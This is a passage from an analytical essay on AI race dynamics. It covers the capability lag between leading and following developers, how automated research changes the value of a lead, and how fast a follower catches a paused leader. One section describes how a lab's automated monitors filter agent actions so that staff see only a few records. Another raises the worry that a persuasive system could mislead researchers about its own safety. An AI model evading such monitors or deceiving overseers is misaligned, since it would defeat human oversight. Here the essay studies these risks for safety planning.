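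K3 nevertheless completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker may need only one success, and AISI estimates that a full run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated failures would be riskier for the attacker in real life. Still, K3's average should probably give little reassurance to anyone protecting a small, badly defended company.

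The lag seems to have been similar since then. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built for cyber tasks and finds that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a contrasting result from a test by the Israeli company A Security. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. But each set contained only 14 flaws, and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%, so DeepSeek led by one flaw per run. The test also included no Anthropic model. Still, the result suggests that a follower can catch up at finding ordinary flaws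 while remaining well behind at the hardest attacks.

### Biological and chemical knowledge

A lead in biology or chemistry is useful only until the follower's model can provide enough knowledge to do serious harm. For some kinds of knowledge, this may already have happened. The best models reached AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They are also better than experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed.

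Limited evidence suggests that followers aren't far behind. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Answering questions well isn't the same as helping someone make a weapon, so a better test would be whether novices who use a model succeed at laboratory work more often than novices who don't.

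Anthropic separates two levels of danger in its policy. A model at the lower level could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. At the higher level, a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A lead would now be most valuable at the higher level. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise governments on early detection, and a leading developer could do this during a pause. But detection systems take a long time to build, so a six-month lead might allow time for the advice but very little of the construction.

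### Persuasion

A rival with a very persuasive system could use it to influence elections or recruit helpers. It is less clear how the leading developer should use the time before that happens, because people's susceptibility to persuasion can't be patched like a software flaw. A government could require labels on AI-generated messages or warn the public, and either might help a little.

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model, and comparing any change with that of a control group. To measure a lead in persuasion, they would need to run the same experiment on the leader's and follower's models. CAISI's five domains don't include persuasion, and AISI's open-weight comparison covers only cyber tasks.

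Persuasion could also cause trouble during the pause. The leading developer's safety researchers would work daily with its most persuasive system and would have to decide whether to trust the system's outputs about its own safety. This makes the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder to catch.

### One general ability or several?

Many of these distinctions would matter less if one general ability drove all the others. The same training makes a model better at coding, planning and long tasks, and all three help with hacking, AI research and safety research. A developer six months ahead overall would then be about six months ahead in each field, and a government could use a general index without worrying much about its parts.

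CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro seem at first to contradict this, since the model was far behind GPT-5.5 on cyber security and abstract puzzles but close to it in mathematics and science. Scores near the maximum can explain the small gap in mathematics, but not the gap on FrontierScience, a science test where GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%.

But OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile. CAISI rated it slightly below DeepSeek's model overall, and on the eight benchmarks that both took, their scores were within four points on seven and seven points apart on the eighth. Both scored 32% on the cyber test and 74% on FrontierScience. The uneven gaps are therefore probably due to some tests separating strong models from weaker ones much better than others do, rather than to a special Chinese weakness in cyber security. However, CAISI had run only part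 of the cyber test on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest using a formula that assumes a single general ability, so the exact match on that test is partly a product of that assumption.

CAISI chose that formula for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". That performance is some further support for a general ability, but less than it might seem, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Scores in different fields would therefore rise together even if the fields had little to do with each other. A leader needs to know whether models released at about the same time differ by similar amounts in every field, and the near-match between GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's model is better evidence on that.

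Estimates of the lag are also broadly similar across fields. Barry's figure of six to seven months on cyber tasks is very close to the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for Chinese models across dozens of tests, even though Tom's Hardware singles out cyber security as an area where those models fall short. The table shows CAISI's overall estimates for two models alongside AISI's cyber results.

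| Model | Overall lag | Lag on short cyber tasks | Lag on the simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months | more than 7 months |

For GLM-5.2, the overall lag falls between the two cyber figures, and the same may be true for DeepSeek's model. The choice of cyber test changed the measured lag by two or three months, so a leader could misjudge its lead by that much even if it was right to focus on cyber.

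Kimi K3 is the hardest case for the general view, because it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking but was far behind the best American models at attacking software. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. American developers restrict what their public models will do in cyber security, so a follower that trains on those models' answers would see few advanced attacks. But apart from the Arena ranking, K3's results would also fit a general lag of about six months, which would put it level with American models from before the April jump.

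All this evidence is about released models, and most of it concerns cyber tasks. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its own figures, and biology and persuasion still need to be tested directly despite the agreement elsewhere. To judge how soon a rival will become dangerous, I would start with the overall lag and allow two or three months either way.

A leader planning a pause also has to compare how capable its systems are in different fields. Developers improve their systems fastest where they can score the results, and a faster training run is much easier to score than a proof that a model is honest. A leader could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold with systems that are excellent at making the next model stronger but only moderately useful for making it safe. If general ability drives performance in every field instead, a system that can automate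 AI research should be able to do alignment research at about the same time, and the leader will have help with safety when it needs it most. The leader can find out which situation it is in before it pauses by listing the safety problems it hopes to solve during the pause and checking how many have a test that its automated researchers could use to measure progress.

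## How faster research changes what a lead in months is worth

When a leader's systems automate AI research, each month of its lead represents more progress. Suppose AI makes the leader advance five times as fast as before, so that it covers in three months what used to take 15. If the leader then stops, a follower three months behind needs 15 months to catch up at the old pace, or three months if it has gained the same speed-up.

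Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's hope that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This requires the leader to speed up more than the follower. Acceleration can also shorten a lead, because a fixed advantage in effective compute amounts to fewer months when progress is faster. If the follower stays the same number of months behind, however, faster research makes the lead more valuable.

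### Why progress speeds up less than the work does

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show the largest gain in code output, a smaller one in staff productivity and the smallest in research speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Staff who answered a survey thought that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But in August the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

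Part of the reason is that AI speeds up some steps and not others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

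If coding takes 60% of a project and AI does it ten times as fast, the project goes 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in a similar way, as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Better technology gives a developer more AI research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In a model like this, a large speed-up requires that share to keep shrinking.

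Computing power is the other constraint, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L in a standard economic formula:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace it. A team with plenty of labour might use less compute by designing its experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The table applies the formula, with equal weights, to cases where labour grows and compute doesn't.

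| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.8× effort | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3× | 30× | 266× |

In the AI Futures Project's model, a research workforce a thousand times larger made progress only 25 times faster, which is close to the middle row. In the top row, no amount of AI labour would more than double the effort.

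Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing over that period, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted from staff to compute. They got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

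They don't have enough data to tell which estimate is right. They had 27 observations, and because they had no yearly figures for research compute, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. For the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

### A six-month lag in Gan's takeoff model

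Gan's model shows how much a fixed lag can come to contain. Its capability index F starts at 0, when AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when they surpass human scientists in every field. Progress follows the law

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. He makes research at F = 1 ten times as productive as at F = 0. Compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capability research.

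Because returns to compute are limited, a developer's effort has surprisingly little effect on when it reaches F = 1. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a developer that halves its research share gets there only 4.1 months later, after 22.1 months instead of 18, partly because its compute keeps growing.

Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so the path is an assumption about a future takeoff and not a measurement. With his inputs, the law works out to

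F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.4922 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

with t in months. The next table applies this formula to a leader and to a follower that stays exactly six months behind it on the same path. The last column divides the gap by the leader's pace at month 0.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap in months of progress at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 16 |
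| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 | 26 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 | 57 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the gap grows from about 0.10 to 0.71. By the end, the leader is advancing 28 times as fast as at the start. Better AI accounts for a factor of 10 and extra compute for a factor of 2.8. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a lag of six months at the start of the takeoff and about ten days at the end.

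Most of the growth in the gap depends on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive. If better AI did not make research more productive and the takeoff still lasted 18 months, growth in compute would only about double the gap from the same six-month lag, from 0.23 at month 6 to 0.45 at month 18. A leader that wants to know what its lead will be worth therefore needs to know how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

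### Can the speed-up feed on itself?

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, the improved systems find further improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, projected that this process would lead to superintelligence in 2027. In the AI Futures Project's newer example, which Gan uses, getting from automated coding to systems better than any human scientist takes 18 months.

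The case for an explosion is that AI labour grows with the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement in algorithms A as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where θ sets the overall pace, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. (This φ is a fixed number, unlike the one in Gan's law.) If AI can do everything a human researcher does and labour easily replaces compute, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1.

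Small differences in the sum around 1 greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the first ten take 35 months and the next ten take less than nine months. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the first ten take about ten years. Davidson and Houlden asked in 2025 how quick and big an explosion would be, which depends on how far the sum exceeds 1 and for how long. Whitfill and Wu consider a sum above 1 possible, but describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

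If labour can't replace compute, an explosion has to meet a much stricter requirement: φ alone must exceed 1. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Whether an explosion is plausible therefore depends heavily on σ, which they couldn't determine.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, which doesn't require knowing σ. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product is then above 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more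 than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

They estimated the real figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

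This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If research effort grew as before, the threshold would fall to about 9% at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, and to 7% at the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's author guessed. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up staff labour by about 1.55 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is less than 3% per point, well below all three thresholds.

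Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part becomes the bottleneck or no gains remain. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress could also speed up in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding, but remain slow elsewhere. In a 2025 METR survey that they cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. But in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

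A developer might not notice when its loop of AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this happens when improvements passed from one generation of AI to the next start to compound, which can occur before anyone sees progress accelerate. More chips or staff can also produce fast progress without this compounding. A leading developer that watches only its test scores could therefore misjudge what its lead will be worth in a year.

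### What companies have measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces an index meant to measure how much of the company's research AI performs. The index is based on internal work records and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

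The next table compares the share that Claude leads with other measurements from inside and outside the companies. The last row shows Epoch AI's finding, as described in a report by the US think tank IFP.

| What they measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours that its agents complete | OpenAI | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October |
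| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | METR | 1.4–2× |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain with Mythos Preview | Anthropic | about 4× |
| An outsider's guess for Anthropic's staff | Redwood Research | about 1.55× |
| Anthropic's research pace compared with having no AI | Anthropic | significantly faster, but less than 2× |
| How fast Anthropic's models improve, compared with before October 2025 | METR | 1.9× |
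| Best score of any developer on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | no recent speed-up as of August 2026 |

The first two rows show AI quickly taking over research work, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from work where Claude only collaborates. Similarly, OpenAI's agents could complete twice as many tasks without doubling the rate of progress if those tasks weren't limiting the pace of research.

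OpenAI's allocation of compute is better evidence that its agents are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Compute used this way can't run experiments, so OpenAI presumably thinks the agents' work is worth the lost experiments. But the share must have begun at 1% or less, so its 100-fold rise does not mean the agents made a 100-fold contribution to research.

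METR's figure is the closest to what a leader needs to know, because it describes how fast the models improve. But AI may not account for all of the increase. METR also notes that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's more cautious judgment two months earlier, in August, which concerned only AI's contribution.

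Epoch's finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier does, or METR may have seen unreleased models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued in the spring that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. If Mythos was just a much larger model, that would be a one-time jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May, Todd thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

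The index has jumped again since August. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eight points above September's GPT-6 Astra, a gain that would usually take more than six months. Two jumps in a year make an acceleration more likely, but the index always jumps when new models are released, and the next few releases will be better evidence. For now, the best estimate seems to be that progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of somewhat less than two, so a six-month lead there would amount to at most a year of progress at the old pace.

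### Do followers speed up too?

A follower can also use AI in its research, but its systems are weaker. In Gan's model, a developer's research productivity depends on the capability of its own AI. By his formula, the leader's research is ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff as it was at the start, and the research of a follower six months behind is 2.0 times as productive. The leader's research is therefore about five times as productive as the follower's, before counting any difference in chips.

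Followers could reduce this advantage by renting the leader's models. If the leader sold access to each model three months after building it, a follower could do its research with AI at the leader's month-15 level. Its research would then be 3.1 times as productive as at the start, and more than 1.5 times as productive as with its own systems. A leader that paused but kept selling access to its best model for research would help its rivals catch up. It could avoid some of this by removing the abilities that matter most for AI research from the models it sells, but it would lose some revenue.

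IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses and those it sells, giving the company a great deal of power. The wider gap would also let a leader pause for longer without losing its lead.

But followers don't depend entirely on what the leader sells. Open-weight models are about six months behind, and anyone with enough chips can use them for research. Jack Clark thinks software like AscendGYM, which tests how well AI can make programs run efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips, will be essential if China is to improve its own hardware's efficiency quickly. An AI system that got twice as much out of each Huawei chip would help a Chinese developer as much as doubling its stock of those chips.

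The effect of a chip shortage on a follower depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If labour can't replace compute, a follower with a seventh of the leader's hardware could progress more slowly even with equally good AI. It would also gain less from each improvement in its AI. If labour replaces compute easily, the follower's handicap is smaller, and copying one good model could remove much of it.

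### What faster research does for safety work

The AI systems that speed up capability research could also speed up safety research, so that each month of a pause would achieve more. How much safety work fits into a lead depends on all three speed-ups:

safety work = lag × leader's speed-up × safety speed-up / follower's speed-up

The result is in months of work at the old pace. The formula uses the leader's speed-up while it was building its lead and the follower's speed-up during the pause, and assumes that each stays constant. The table applies the formula to a three-month lag.

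| Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Safety speed-up | Catch-up time | Safety work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 days | about 5 weeks |

The danger is in the last row, where the leader gained its three months before AI helped much with research, and the follower now has AI that makes it five times as fast. A leader that stops just before the speed-up could lose this lead in under three weeks if its rival automates research in the meantime.

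Safety research might more than double in speed. In an experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. But progress on this problem could be scored, as with the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study. By Amdahl's law, if half of all safety work still depends on people, AI can at most double the overall pace.

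Gan more cautiously assumes that better AI does not speed up safety research. In his main calibration, a month of safety research at the normal level of effort always lowers later danger by about 8%, however capable the AI is. If safety research became ten times as productive over the takeoff, as he assumes capability research does, a month near the end would lower danger by 58%. Pausing also frees compute for safety research, which got only about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research in one week in July, according to Mint. But extra compute also has diminishing returns. By Gan's formula, moving all capability compute to safety gives safety research 11 times as much compute but makes it progress only 2.2 times as fast.

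These gains favour a late pause, when AI can help the most, but a late pause is also harder to time. On Gan's path, capability rises by 0.013 in the first month of the takeoff and by 0.25 in the last, so a month's delay in noticing a danger lets the system advance 19 times as far near the end as at the start. He also assumes that three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

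People already do only a small part of the monitoring that would have to catch a problem. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at once in August. Automated monitors check each action before the agent takes it, and a second system picks out about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. Staff see about 50 of those records. If research ran five times as fast, the two weeks staff took to investigate a warning would bring as much progress as ten weeks at the old pace. A leader that meant to stop at 0.75 on Gan's index but reacted a month late would already have reached 1.

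## How fast a follower catches a leader that has stopped

A follower that relies partly on diffusion should slow down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because there is less left to copy. Gan turns this idea into an equation for the catch-up time.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion also closes a fixed share δ of the gap *G* between it and the leader, so the follower's total speed is

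a + δG

If δ is 10% a month, a follower 30 points behind gains 3 points a month from diffusion, and one 10 points behind gains 1.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after *t* months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

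Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, diffusion is contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

The calendar lag comes from the same quantities. A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

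catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1. The follower continues at the same speed, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The more the follower has relied on diffusion, the higher the ratio.

In Gan's main example, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, so the ratio is 2. That requires *u* to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplied about 80% of the follower's progress before the leader stopped. The monthly share δ is then about 13%. The table applies the formula to this follower, measuring the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

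| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower takes a year to catch up, twice as long as someone counting down the lag would expect. It closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

The result is sensitive to the starting figures. If the catch-up time is still 12 months but the lag is four, diffusion must have supplied 94% of the follower's progress. If the lag is eight months, the share is 58%. A six-month lag and a nine-month catch-up time also give 58%, because the share depends only on the ratio of the lag to the catch-up time.

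Gan's full model also lets the follower do research faster as it gets more chips and better AI. When fitted to the same 6 and 12 months, the model gives a similar diffusion share of 81%.

### A leader that slows down

A leader could also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards the level at which the leader's progress balances the follower's:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

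A follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. It eventually overtakes a slower leader, unless the leader finishes development first. In the example above, the follower's own research runs at 20% of the old pace, so the leader could slow to 20% of that pace and stay ahead.

Slowing down shortens the time a leader could later stop before a follower caught it. By the same formulas, this catch-up time falls from 12 months towards 6.8 if the leader halves its speed, and towards 1.6 months if it slows to a quarter of its old speed. If the leader in the second case then found a fault that forced it to stop completely, it would have less than seven weeks to repair the fault before the follower caught up.

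In the full model, a leader that normally gives half its compute to capability research could cut that share to 0.86% without the follower ever overtaking it. If the leader cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. If the follower's research were equivalent to 10% of the leader's compute, the minimum would rise to 5%.

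### A fixed gap can hide a shrinking margin

If two countries pause together, the capability gap stays the same while both comply. But both can keep receiving chips, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can advance. In Gan's model, growth in compute doubles the speed of research every year.

In his main example, a follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. One that waits a year needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a violation would therefore catch the first follower before it reached the leader's level but not the second, even though every capability test during that year would have shown the same gap.

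The table compares followers that all start six months behind. The first column converts Gan's figures for the follower's own research into the share of the leader's compute needed to produce that much research.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
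| 1.7% (main example) | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 7–8% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | none | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Catch-up time falls faster for the followers lower in the table because extra chips speed up research but not diffusion. The follower in the last row needs less than six months to catch up even at the start, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

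For a follower that doesn't rely on diffusion, Gan gives the catch-up time at the start of the pause as

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ]

where L is the lag, κ is the follower's research capacity compared with the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth of that capacity, about 0.058 here. This formula is useful for competition between American companies, which can have similar amounts of compute and be only weeks apart. A rival that is one month behind with equal compute would catch up in about 29 days. A company that stopped alone could therefore lose its lead at home long before any Chinese developer reached it.

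In Gan's main example, a country can recover from being overtaken. A follower that moves ahead has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the leader finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. But the follower would have had the stronger system for at least two years, which could be long enough to do serious damage with it. If the two countries had equal research capacity, the former leader would not have this speed advantage to help it recover.

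### Where the 12 months come from

Gan's preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says that he checked all of its output. Readers can verify the simple formulas by hand, but checking the figures of 8.6 and 5.7 months requires running the full model.

The inputs are a bigger concern than the algebra. Gan took them from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 collection of proposals assembled in about a week. The post puts the American lead at "about 4-8 months". It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, arguing that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It shows no calculation for either figure.

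Gan then works backwards from those two judgments to infer the share of progress that comes from diffusion. Because the 80% is derived from the AI Futures Project's estimate, it is not independent evidence for that estimate.

The way diffusion fades is also an assumption. If the follower kept learning from the frozen leader at its initial rate until it caught up, a six-month lag would take six months to close. A thief who copied the leader's model could close it immediately. Distillation probably falls between these cases and Gan's, because a follower can keep collecting answers from the leader's last model as long as that model is on sale. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, so the final part of the gap might take longer to close than the formula suggests.

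The model also assumes that the follower continues at full speed. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare and research rather than to build AGI. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down if the United States did, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Either could lengthen the catch-up time. But the 12-month estimate is for a halt by the whole United States. If only one American company stopped, Chinese developers could switch to copying its American rivals.

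### Evidence that followers depend on the leader

The strongest direct evidence of diffusion is about distillation. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). That month, OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

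Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, puts the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges. Of these, Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. No independent party has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with all four companies.

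A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a follower learned from them. SCSP's account of MiniMax is more informative about timing, because it reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release. A developer that works this way would run out of better models to copy soon after the leader stopped releasing them.

Chinese documents confirm that distilling US models is widespread, although many of them describe small projects. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former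 Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

The case of Kimi K3 is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop notes that he gave no details of how the government knew. Fable became generally available in June and K3 came out in July, so distillation from the released model could have affected only the last few weeks of K3's development.

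The behaviour of the lag provides indirect evidence. The security company Recorded Future estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. That overlaps with the AI Futures Project's four to eight months in August 2026, and with the six or seven months that seem most likely now. Gan's equation predicts this kind of stability. When the leader moves at a steady speed ν, the follower settles at a lag of

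(1 − a/ν)/δ

With the figures from the main example, the lag is six months at the leader's old pace. If the leader doubled its speed and the follower's own research didn't speed up, the lag would rise only to 6.8 months, because a faster leader opens a larger gap, which gives the follower more to copy.

But in Gan's model, a follower could also stay six months behind without copying anything if it had half the leader's compute and its compute grew at the same rate. A stable lag is therefore evidence of diffusion only to the extent that Chinese developers have much less than half the leader's compute.

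The essay *America First* uses the same dependence to argue that the US might slow global progress on its own. It notes that some people who warn that China will overtake the US if American companies slow down also say that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. If Chinese developers do rely on copying, China is much less likely to overtake the US in this way. The essay describes its case as speculative and its evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets". It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's capability comes from American models, which is close to Gan's diffusion share.

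Even if diffusion supplies 80% of China's progress, a US slowdown wouldn't hold China back indefinitely. The other 20% is enough for Gan's follower to catch up within a year. An American halt would stop both countries only if Chinese developers did almost no research of their own.

### Evidence of independent progress

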